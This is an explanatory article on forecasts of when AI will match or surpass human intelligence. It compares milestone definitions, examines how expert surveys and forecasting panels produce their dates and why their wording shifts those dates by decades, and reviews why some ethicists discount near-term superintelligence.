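# When AI might surpass human intelligence, and why many ethicists discount near-term superintelligence

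## What is being forecast, and how to read a date

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually matching or surpassing people at most kinds of work. AI researchers, professional forecasters and the heads of AI companies publish timelines, and lawmakers and safety researchers use them to judge how long they have to prepare.

In late 2026, the published dates differed by more than twenty years. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, put the chance of this at somewhat less than 50%. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a Forecasting Research Institute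 survey from April and May 2026, the median expert put artificial general intelligence at 2050. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, rejected the trend lines behind the early dates because he found, in data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies, that systems were coping with much shorter tasks than the trend lines imply.

Forecast dates differ partly because people disagree about how fast AI is improving. They also differ because people are forecasting different events under different assumptions. A single year leaves out most of what each person believes.

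### Six milestones

Six milestones come up repeatedly. Lifland and his colleagues use two of them, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) come from the surveys of AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) gives the exact wording of both. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word "superintelligence" as the title of his 2014 book, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives a short version of the idea. The table lists the milestones roughly from least to most demanding.

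| Milestone | What the AI can do | Physical work included? |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI research, so well that a company would rather keep only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI | No |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Most intellectual tasks, about as well as people; each forecaster fills in the details | Usually not |
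| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks, better than top human experts | No |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes |
| Full automation of labor (FAOL) | Every occupation, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes |
| Superintelligence | Virtually all cognitive tasks, much better than the best humans | No |

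The order is only rough, because the milestones differ in the range of work they cover as well as the level of ability they require. SAR covers a single profession, so an AI could reach it and still be a poor lawyer. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) includes an even lower milestone, the Automated Coder, at which a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. TED-AI covers nearly all desk work but no manual work. HLMI includes manual work, such as wiring a new house, and the machine must do it more cheaply than an electrician. Superintelligence requires the highest level of cognitive ability but no manual ability, so it could in principle arrive before HLMI.

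AGI is the loosest of the six. The Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel a strict definition: a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The forecasting site Metaculus uses four conditions. 80,000 Hours points out in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that these are too strict in one way, because one of them requires robotics, and too lax in another, because a system could meet all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The AI Futures Project has used "AGI" to mean TED-AI. The Romanian site Playtech, in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, reported a Cybernews survey of October 2026 in which AGI meant a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as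 a well-trained person. Of the 103 researchers surveyed, 22.3% said that AGI already exists. The sample is too small to reveal much about the field, but the term is used so loosely that, within six months, one group of experts could place "AGI" in the past and another in the middle of the century.

AI matching people and AI far surpassing them are also separate events. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely it was that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within a given time after HLMI. The median answers were 10% for two years after and 60% for thirty years after. Most of those researchers, then, did not treat a date for HLMI as a date for superintelligence. Forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI ability rises rapidly because AI systems improve their successors, put the two dates close together. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, expects a SAR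 to lead quickly to TED-AI or beyond, because the company that has one will use it to build better AI.

### Different years without a disagreement

Two forecasters can give dates as far apart as 2029 and 2045 without disagreeing about any fact about AI, if the first is forecasting SAR and the second HLMI. The second may agree that AI research will run without people by 2029, but think that cheap, dexterous robots will take another sixteen years.

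Real surveys contain gaps of this sort, though some are harder to justify. The Hungarian site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reports the newest AI Impacts figures, from answers that researchers gave in December 2024 and AI Impacts published in September 2026. The 50% date was 2042 for HLMI and 2098, 56 years later, for the automation of all occupations. Yet an occupation is a bundle of tasks, as 80,000 Hours remarks, and if machines do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation would take another half-century to automate.

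Grace and colleagues, who had found an even wider gap in 2023, say they do not know the cause, but they note that the two questions differed in more than the key word. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The FAOL question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about concrete jobs may have made people more cautious. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add two more guesses. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or they may have answered about when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them to "think feasibility, not adoption". Whichever explanation is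 right, a change of wording moved the answer by decades, which is a reason to treat both dates with caution.

The distinction between ability and effect also causes problems well beyond that survey. In thezvi, Mowshowitz lists things a "timeline" might count down to, including an AI with some particular skill, a visible impact on the physical world, the moment when people drop out of AI research, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. These could be years apart.

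*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed US adults and staff of the AI company Anthropic to try to separate expectations about what AI will be able to do from expectations about its effects. It found that 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The groups were closer on effects. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong, so on this measure the groups differed mainly over what AI will be able to do. Over half of the staff, against 5% of US workers, also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030. This difference is harder to interpret because the two groups have different jobs and so were in effect answering about different tasks.

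### A year is one point on a curve

A careful forecaster spreads her probability over many years. The headline date is usually the median, the year by which she gives a 50% chance that the milestone will have been reached. The probability she assigns to much earlier years is the early tail of the forecast, and the probability she assigns to much later years is the late tail.

The year people quote from a forecast is sometimes the mode, the single most likely year, rather than the median. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, an April 2025 blog post by a member of the scenario's team, explains why the scenario kept 2027 in its title after its lead forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median for the intelligence explosion to 2028. His mode was still 2027. Others on the team had later medians, and the post suggests reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there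 was roughly a four in five chance of something slower. Many readers will have taken the title for a central estimate.

How much early probability goes with a distant median? The simplest assumption is that every year carries the same chance of the milestone arriving, provided it has not arrived already. The chance of still waiting then halves every *T* years, where *T* is the distance to the median, and the chance of arrival within *t* years is

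1 − 0.5^(*t*/*T*).

If the constant rate holds, a median 20 years away implies about a 29% chance of arrival within ten years. A median 24 years away implies about 25%, and a median 50 years away about 13%. Someone who says "fifty years" and means it as a median is therefore giving the next decade odds of roughly one in eight, though the phrase makes the chance sound smaller. Few people would ignore those odds for an event this large.

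The constant rate is a simplification, and whether it puts too much or too little probability in the early years depends on what one thinks drives progress. If AI research needs several more steps before the milestone is within reach, the yearly chance should start low and climb. If it climbs in a straight line from zero, the exponent in the formula becomes (*t*/*T*)², and the three ten-year figures drop to about 16%, 11% and 3%. If the yearly chance falls over time instead, more of the probability comes early and the rest spreads over a long tail. A comment exchange on the AI Futures Project's blog gives one reason to expect such a tail: computing power and the human research workforce grow more slowly the further out one projects, so a milestone not reached during the boom years may take a long time.

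The constant rate fits the 2023 AI Impacts survey fairly well. Grace and colleagues report a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, which was 24 years off. The formula gives about 11% for the first four years, and the survey's own figure was 10% by 2027. For FAOL, with a median 93 years off, the formula gives about 10% within fourteen years, and the survey figure was 10% by 2037. We shouldn't read too much into this match, because the survey's curve averages the forecasts of people who disagreed with each other. Much of the early probability in such an average comes from a minority, and no single respondent may have held the averaged view. *When Might AI Outsmart Us* (Henshall, 2024) reports that 10% of the experts thought human-level AI as likely as not by 2030, while 18% expected it only after 2100.

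Unlikely outcomes do sometimes happen. In August 2026 the AI Futures forecasters published model-based forecasts of AI-attributable acceleration, which is how many times faster AI progress is than its earlier pace because AI is used in the research. Lifland and colleagues report that even the most aggressive of these forecasts gave less than a 4% chance of a figure of 1.7 or more in November. The forecasters then derived an estimate of 1.7 from a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. One forecast in twenty-five should miss by that much, but a surprise of this size is also a sign that the model may be wrong, so they looked for a faulty assumption as well as moving their dates.

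### Forecasts with an "if" attached

Lifland and colleagues give their 2027 date on the assumption that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development. People repeating the date can easily leave this condition out. In a hypothetical example, a forecaster gives SAR a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if there is no slowdown, and thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would rule 2027 out. Her overall chance for 2027 is then 45%, which is below even odds although her view of the technology hasn't changed. If a slowdown pushed the date to 2032, that would not prove her wrong.

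The 2050 date is conditional in another way, because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked its panel how likely that was, and the median expert said 80%. It then asked when AGI would arrive if it did arrive before 2100, and the experts gave 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 0.8 gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%. The results are approximate because the figures are medians of separate answers. The year by which the panel thought AGI more likely than not is therefore after 2050, probably in the later 2050s. The forecast date is also when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which may be later than when it is built.

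Allowing for these differences narrows the opening disagreement but does not remove it. SAR is narrower than the panel's AGI, so 2027 against 2050 is not a fair comparison. TED-AI is a better match, because an AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would meet the panel's standard for ability, though not necessarily its limit on cost. Lifland and colleagues put the probability of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%, while the panel put the probability of AGI by 2039 at about 20%. The panel answered half a year earlier and without the "no slowdown" condition, but neither difference looks large enough to explain the gap.

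### Who doubts the early dates, and what they doubt

Much of the resistance to near-term dates comes from people who work in AI ethics, and much of the alarm comes from people in AI safety. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) describes the two as research communities with a shared aim but different emphases. AI ethics deals mostly with harms from systems already in use, such as biased decisions, deepfakes, loss of privacy, disputes over intellectual property, and AI's energy consumption. AI safety deals mostly with the consequences of AI becoming capable enough to contest human control, up to and including human extinction. The fields overlap, and research on large language models often belongs to both. Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mainly on the safety side, also wants people to stop calling ethics "near-term" and safety "long-term".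 He argues that the second label only confuses people when leading experts think the decisive event may come within the decade.

Ethicists hold different views of superintelligence, and the phrase "ethicists discount it" covers at least three positions that a person can hold separately.

One reason to discount near-term superintelligence is doubt about the date. Häggström separates the claim that a machine vastly superior to humans is possible from the claim that people can build it in the not-too-distant future. A person can consistently accept the first claim and reject the second, but should change their mind about the second if measured progress is repeatedly faster than they forecast.

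A person may instead doubt the concept of superintelligence. On this view, "much smarter than humans" has no definite meaning, because intelligence consists of many abilities that can't be ranked on a single scale. Even Häggström, who takes superintelligence very seriously, partly agrees. He judged himself smarter than the language model GPT-4 in some respects and less smart in others, with no obvious way to weigh them up. Someone who fully accepts this doubt would think that superintelligence has no particular year of arrival to forecast, just as there is no particular year in which transport becomes better than walking.

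How people rank AI's harms is a separate question from when they expect superintelligence. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which Häggström cites, called in its title for an end to talk of tomorrow's AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. That is a judgement about where attention should go, and someone can make it whether they expect superintelligence in 2030, expect it in 2100 or have no opinion on the date. Similarly, a person who expects superintelligence only in eighty years may still think it the most important problem.

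People in this debate often respond to the wrong objection. Evidence of faster progress may sway someone who doesn't expect superintelligence until 2080, but it doesn't address the objection that the word refers to nothing measurable, or the complaint that a biased system is hurting people this year.

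## How surveys and forecasting panels arrive at a year

The most direct way to estimate when AI will reach a milestone is to ask people who work on it. AI Impacts has done this four times since 2016 with nearly the same questions, so its results also show how researchers' expectations have changed. The 2023 survey is the best one to examine because Grace and her colleagues published the whole procedure. Its main result was an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. The team had to make a series of choices to turn the researchers' answers into that single year, some of which shifted it by decades.

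### Who answers

Grace and colleagues started with everyone who published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, about 21,800 people. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of the addresses didn't work. Of the remaining 18,459 researchers, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

In a pilot, the team offered $50 to about a thousand people and nothing to another thousand. Those offered money replied far more often, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, defends this vagueness in the organization's *FAQ* on the survey's methods (2025). The wording gives people who are very worried about AI, or very tired of hearing about the worry, little basis for deciding whether to take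 part.

A low response rate distorts a survey's result only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. The team looked up public details of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. People who earned their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate, and they expected HLMI about eleven years sooner than everyone else. Roughly reweighting the answers to give this group its proper share moves the 2047 date about a year earlier, which is small compared with the effects of question wording.

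Enthusiasts do not seem to have dominated the survey either, since only 7.6% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI might arrive. That eases the concern about bias, but it also suggests that few respondents had much expertise on the question.

### From three guesses to one curve

A random draw decided whether a researcher answered the HLMI question or the FAOL question, and 1,714 usable answers came in for the first and 774 for the second. Another random draw decided the form of the question. Half of the researchers saw fixed probabilities: in how many years will the chance of HLMI be 10%, 50% and 90%? The other half saw fixed years: how likely is HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years? (For FAOL the last figure was 50 years.)

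Either way, each person supplied three points on a curve that rises over time from 0% towards 100%. To fill in the rest, the team fitted a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers. The chance that the milestone has arrived within *t* years is

*F*(*t*) = [1 / (Γ(*k*) *θ*^*k*)] ∫₀ᵗ *x*^(*k*−1) e^(−*x*/*θ*) d*x*,

where *k* sets the shape of the curve, *θ* stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes it level off at 100%. With *k* = 1 the yearly chance is constant, as in the simple formula for reading a median. With *k* above 1 it starts near zero and climbs. For each respondent, a computer picks the *k* and *θ* that make the squared differences between the curve and the three stated probabilities as small as possible in total.

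A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's answers. Adamczewski (2024) reran the 2023 analysis in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found that the worst fits matched two of a person's answers and largely missed the third. One respondent had given a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which reduced the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in five thousand. The combined result barely changed, however, when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points.

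The method of combining the curves matters more. Grace and her colleagues took the mean of the individual probabilities for each future year, and the headline date is the year in which this mean reaches 50%. If sixty of a hundred respondents gave HLMI an 80% chance by 2047 and the other forty gave it 5%, the mean would be 50% and the published date would be 2047, even though no respondent gave it a 50% chance by that year. If the team had used the median respondent instead, the figure for 2047 would have been 80%.

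The real answers varied about as widely. When Adamczewski pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

Averaging the years themselves would not have worked, because some people answered "never". The team recorded this as 100 million years, which raises the mean of the raw answers to "when will FAOL have a 10% chance?" to about 508,000 years. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem, since a person who says "never" contributes zero to every year. But those zeros also keep the average from reaching high probabilities until very late. With the original method, Adamczewski gets an 80% chance of FAOL only in 2843. That year is so late because a block of respondents put full automation extremely far off or ruled it out, and probably not because anyone in the survey had a view about the twenty-ninth century.

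The mean also changes little when a sceptic gives an even lower probability. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the mean is 5.5%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the mean is still about 5%. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the researchers who gave tiny probabilities had good grounds for them. Adamczewski prefers the median for convenience, but says he has very little confidence that it is the better choice.

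### The dates since 2016

| Answers collected | Respondents | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | not reported | 2042 | 2098 |

For the latest round, according to Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies, and was left with 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, although the 2023 round had 2,778 respondents. The results were published 21 months after the researchers answered, so the 2042 date reflects what they thought at the end of 2024, before they had seen any of the systems of 2025 and 2026.

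The HLMI date moved by one year in the six years to 2022, then moved thirteen years earlier in the next fourteen months. AI Impacts had widened its invitations in 2023 from two conferences to six publication venues, so the drop might have come from asking different people. Grace and her colleagues checked this by comparing researchers from the original two conferences with the newcomers, and found that the two groups' HLMI dates were about three months apart. Researchers had changed their minds, and ChatGPT's release between the two surveys is an obvious possible reason.

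Oddly, though, respondents barely changed their minds about particular abilities. Both rounds asked about the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. On average, the forecast dates for these tasks moved only one year closer, and 11 of the 32 moved further away. Since 2016, the dates for 15 out of 18 tasks had moved later even as the date for HLMI moved earlier. This is partly because most of the tasks were forecast to be less than ten years off, so their dates had little room to move. But a researcher who works out her HLMI date from her beliefs about specific skills should not bring it forward by thirteen years when those beliefs have hardly shifted. The HLMI date probably also reflects a general feeling about how fast AI is progressing.

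In a separate survey in 2019, between the first two rounds, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked researchers when machines would collectively be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks. The combined forecast, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), gave a 50% chance by 2060. That is an easier standard than AI Impacts' "every task", yet the date is almost identical to those of 2016 and 2022. Researchers may think machines will master the last few tasks soon after the rest, or they may have pictured "human-level AI" in both cases and paid little attention to the exact wording.

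### The largest effect of wording

In 2023, the date for HLMI was 2047 and the date for FAOL was 2116, a gap of 69 years. Respondents were randomly assigned to one question or the other, so the two groups should have held similar opinions about AI. The gap must therefore come from the questions and their context.

The gap between HLMI and FAOL already appears in the raw answers, before any curve-fitting. Among respondents asked when the chance would reach 50%, the median answer was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Respondents also expected surgeons and AI researchers to be automated later than HLMI, although a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people would presumably do both jobs. When the AI researchers in the FAOL group named occupations that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose jobs like their own, in computing and mathematics (91 mentions),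 followed by jobs in the sciences (77).

Adamczewski found that answers about full automation of labor (FAOL) for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. The average falls between them, where there are few answers, so it hardly describes a typical opinion.

The choice between fixed years and fixed probabilities has a smaller effect, but it still shifts the forecast by many years. For HLMI, the combined curve reached 50% after 17 years among people asked to name years, and after 34 years among people asked to name probabilities. The median answer from people asked when the chance would be 50% was 20 years. People asked how likely HLMI was within 20 years gave a median of 30%, and their median reached 50% only at 40 years. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' forecasts, which were about 2040 and about 2057.

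Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of the same question and weights them equally. The combined forecast, using the median respondent, gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He argues that a single figure prevents people from choosing whichever date suits them, and he has some evidence that they do choose this way. Of 20 articles citing the 2023 survey, seven gave at least one of the two dates. One gave both, and six gave only the HLMI date of 2047, the earlier of the two contradictory answers.

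Pooling the answers is fair if there's no reason to prefer one wording, but it doesn't remove the contradiction. Averaging "20 years" and "70 years" gives a date that neither group had in mind. There is some reason to lean towards the HLMI answers. The researchers estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they entered it, and when Grace and her colleagues projected those rates forward, the median area reached it in 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But if the questions about actual jobs made people more cautious, the FAOL answers may be more careful.

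So neither 2047 nor 2116 can be trusted, even to within a few decades, as an estimate of what AI researchers believe. Changes between rounds that used the same wording are better evidence, because the wording should bias each round by about the same amount. Since 2022 both dates have moved earlier, HLMI by 18 years and FAOL by 66. The earlier FAOL figures are less reliable, because only 97 people answered that question in 2016 and 202 in 2022.

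### Asking about superintelligence itself

Most surveys cover only human-level AI. Two older ones also covered superintelligence, and people in the debate have often contrasted them.

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom invited researchers in AI and the theory of AI to complete a short questionnaire, which they reproduce in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) modestly, as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median respondent gave a 50% chance that HLMI would exist by some time between 2040 and 2050, and expected superintelligence within another thirty years.

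In the AI Impacts figures, HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, and the researchers' median estimate of the chance of vastly better machines within thirty years of HLMI was 60%. Together, these give about a 30% chance (0.5 × 0.6) that HLMI arrives by 2047 and superintelligence follows within thirty years. Cases in which HLMI arrives after 2047 and superintelligence follows quickly would raise the total chance of superintelligence by 2077, though not necessarily to 50%, so adding thirty years to 2047 doesn't give a reliable median date. The survey question, which AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives in full, also counted machines that were "vastly cheaper" as vastly better, so a machine could qualify without being more intelligent than a person.

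The computer scientist Oren Etzioni thought Müller and Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In 2016 he asked senior researchers honoured as fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) when superintelligence, as Bostrom defined it, would be achieved. Eighty fellows replied, 41% of those he asked. None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* under the title *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*.

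Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, replied in the same magazine. They objected that Etzioni had asked about timing but drawn a conclusion about danger, and that Bostrom's case for concern doesn't depend on superintelligence being close. They were right about the title, because a fellow who expected superintelligence in 2060 and feared disaster would have ticked "more than 25 years", and Etzioni would have counted her among the experts who saw no threat.

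The two sets of dates are also closer than the dispute suggests. "More than 25 years" covered every date from 2041 on, so anyone who expected superintelligence in 2075, as many of Müller and Bostrom's respondents did, would have chosen it too. The clearest disagreement is over the 20 fellows who said "never", because we can't tell from Müller and Bostrom's median how many of their respondents thought the same. Etzioni's survey does show that very few senior researchers in 2016 expected superintelligence by 2041, since only six of his 80 respondents did.

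The small Cybernews survey of October 2026 that Playtech reported also asked about superintelligence, and its results differ greatly from those of the 2016 poll, though the evidence is weak. Only 12.7% of respondents put superintelligence more than 25 years away, while 20.6% expected it in six to ten years and 5.9% thought it already existed. The respondents were people who had written papers or preprints on AI, a looser group than AAAI fellows, so the difference from 2016 reflects both a change of opinion and a change of people, in unknown proportions.

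### Panels of forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly puts new questions to a standing panel of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It also questions superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments. The 2050 date for AGI came from the experts and assumes AGI arrives before 2100. Under the same assumption, the superforecasters' median was 2047.

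The institute can settle a question about something as vague as AGI by asking what panel members will agree on, but the answers are easy to misread. Commenters on *Introducing LEAP*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the panel, discussed one misreading. The experts had estimated that 23% of the panel would pick a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030 as the closest match to events, but the institute's report presented the figure as their probability of that scenario. An expert who was sure that rapid progress would not happen could still have answered 23% if she expected about a quarter of her colleagues to disagree. The institute corrected the wording. For the AGI question, the experts do estimate a probability, but of agreement among the experts rather than of AGI itself.

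On Metaculus, anyone can enter a forecast and revise it at any time, and the site combines the forecasts into a running median. Grace and her colleagues report that the median for the first general AI system was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in early 2025. By 26 July 2026, the median listed on the site was October 2032, from about 1,900 forecasters. This was slightly later than in early 2025, although many other forecasts had moved earlier over the same period. The median for a "weakly general" AI, which has to meet easier conditions, was August 2028.

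In 2023 these methods pointed to roughly the same period. Metaculus forecast 2039, a group of experienced forecasters called Samotsvety forecast 2043, and the researchers AI Impacts surveyed forecast 2047 for HLMI. By mid-2026 the forecasts from Metaculus and the LEAP experts were about eighteen years apart. The institute's strict definition of AGI must explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it, because moving from weakly general to general AI on Metaculus adds only about four years.

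Forecasters' past accuracy doesn't yet favour earlier or later dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later.

### How much the answers can bear

The AI Impacts surveys reach researchers who publish. Because the leading companies now publish less, the survey team thinks their researchers are probably under-represented in the latest round, according to Portfolio. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at the frontier companies. With more company staff in the sample, the dates forecast in the survey would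 probably be earlier.

It is harder to say whether they would also be better. Company researchers see unreleased systems and know what their colleagues are working on. They have also chosen to spend their careers on the idea that AI is about to become very powerful, and many of them will make money if investors believe it too. Metaculus also has a selection problem, because its forecasters choose their questions, and people who think AGI is a silly idea are unlikely to forecast when it will arrive.

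Survey respondents have little reason to try hard. AI Impacts pays them $50 for a survey that takes a median of 16 minutes, however carefully they answer. Nobody can check a forecast for 2042 for years, and by then most respondents will have forgotten making it. Metaculus scores its forecasters, which should encourage more care, but on a question that may stay open into the 2030s, they get their scores too late to learn much from them.

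Grace and her colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI rather than in forecasting, and note that specialists have often forecast badly in their own subjects. About 200 respondents in 2023 gave a milestone a lower chance of having been reached by a later year than by an earlier one, which is logically impossible. The team removed those answers, but those respondents may well have had trouble with the other questions too.

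In a large sample, errors that point in different directions cancel out, which is the usual defence of these surveys, but the effect of a wording that pushes everyone the same way remains. More responses only make the estimate of that effect more precise. After 2,778 responses, the FAOL date was still 69 years later than the HLMI date.

Forecasting skill may affect the date less than expected. The superforecasters qualified for their forecasting record, not for their knowledge of AI, yet their date was only three years earlier than the LEAP experts' 2050. If poor technique were the main reason for the experts' date, the superforecasters should have given a more different one. Both groups used the institute's definition of AGI and its condition that AGI arrives before 2100, so comparing them can't reveal a bias that comes from the question itself.

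In the *FAQ*, Grace advises treating the survey figures as rough estimates and responding with more dedicated analysis instead of acting on the exact numbers. She adds that people who ignore the figures would still have to guess. A government that decides how quickly to regulate AI is already assuming some date, and she would rather it heard from a few thousand fairly well-informed people than relied on an unstated guess.

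## Why the answer is so often 20 to 50 years, and how such dates have fared

People who give a quick guess at when AI will match human ability often say 20 to 50 years. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, gave a well-known version of this estimate in a CBS interview. He said that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but that he now thought it might take 20 years or less (LessWrong, *CBS interview with Geoffrey Hinton published March 25th, 2023*). The University of Toronto's *CBS News travels to Toronto to explore the future of AI* and News On 6's *"Godfather Of Artificial Intelligence" Weighs In On The Past And Potential* give almost the same wording.

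Hinton was therefore describing a belief he had just dropped. His remark is good evidence of what a leading researcher thought until about 2022, but it doesn't support holding that range today. Others in the field were less worried in 2023. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, told the same programme, without naming a year, that he didn't think current technology naturally leads to artificial general intelligence, or that "we're close to that".

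The range also fairly summarizes the surveys available to writers on AI around 2020. The median dates in Müller and Bostrom's survey, AI Impacts' 2016 survey and one by the computer scientist Toby Walsh ran from 2040 to 2061. Those dates are 20 to 41 years from 2020, so "20 to 50 years" covers them all and extends slightly beyond the latest.

Nobody appears to have surveyed AI ethicists about dates, so we don't know what a typical ethicist expects. Philosophers who write about AGI have tended to call the predictions imprecise instead of offering their own. An ethicist who says "twenty to fifty years" is probably repeating, indirectly, what AI researchers said in the 2010s. That is reasonable, but AI researchers have since changed their estimates.

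### The distance has been shrinking

The table gives the number of years from each survey to its median date. The last column does the same for the full automation of labor (FAOL), where the survey included it.

| Survey | Median date for human-level AI | Years away | Years away, FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 2040–2050 | 27–38 | not asked |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 122 |
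| AI Impacts, 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 142 |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 93 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 2042 | about 18 | about 74 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 | not asked |

The first three dates for human-level AI are well within the 20-to-50-year range. The 2023 figure is near the lower edge, and the December 2024 figure is below it. The 2026 panel's date is a little over thirty years away, which is within the range, but it is close to the lower edge if we assume that AGI arrives this century. The Metaculus median for a general AI system was about six years away in July 2026, far below the range.

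The FAOL answers have never been between 20 and 50 years away, so the claim that AI researchers expect human-level AI in that time is based only on the HLMI wording.

Even a single survey can give very different forecasts. The blog Slate Star Codex notes that Müller and Bostrom's survey had a median of 2040 but a mean of 2081. Among the hundred leading AI researchers in that sample, the median was 2050. A writer in 2013 could therefore have reported a forecast of 27, 37 or 68 years.

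The distances in the table also show whether researchers changed their minds. If nothing surprising happens, a forecast date should stay roughly the same, so the distance to it should shrink by a year every year. Forecasts from AI Impacts' respondents followed this pattern almost exactly between 2016 and 2022, but in both later rounds the distance shrank by much more than a year per year. Between Müller and Bostrom's survey and the 2016 one, the forecast date moved later, even though AI had been improving faster than most people expected. Slate Star Codex attributes this mainly to differences in who was surveyed, since Müller and Bostrom had recruited partly at AGI conferences. AI Impacts had also set a harder test.

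A range quoted from memory does not reflect these changes. "Twenty to fifty years" meant 2036 to 2066 in 2016, but it means 2046 to 2076 in 2026. Someone who gave that answer in both years moved their forecast ten years later, probably without noticing, while the researchers' median moved nineteen years earlier.

### How Hinton's dates moved

Hinton kept revising his estimate after 2023. In April 2025 he told CBS that superintelligence might come in 4 to 19 years, with "a good chance it'll be here in 10 years or less", according to PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades*. This was a bigger change than it appears from the numbers alone, because his 2023 estimate was for general-purpose AI, and superintelligence is a more demanding milestone.

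In October 2026, Jensen Huang, the longtime head of the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly attacked Hinton's forecasts. Constantin (2026) reports in *'We're creating alien beings'* that Hinton answered Huang and joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

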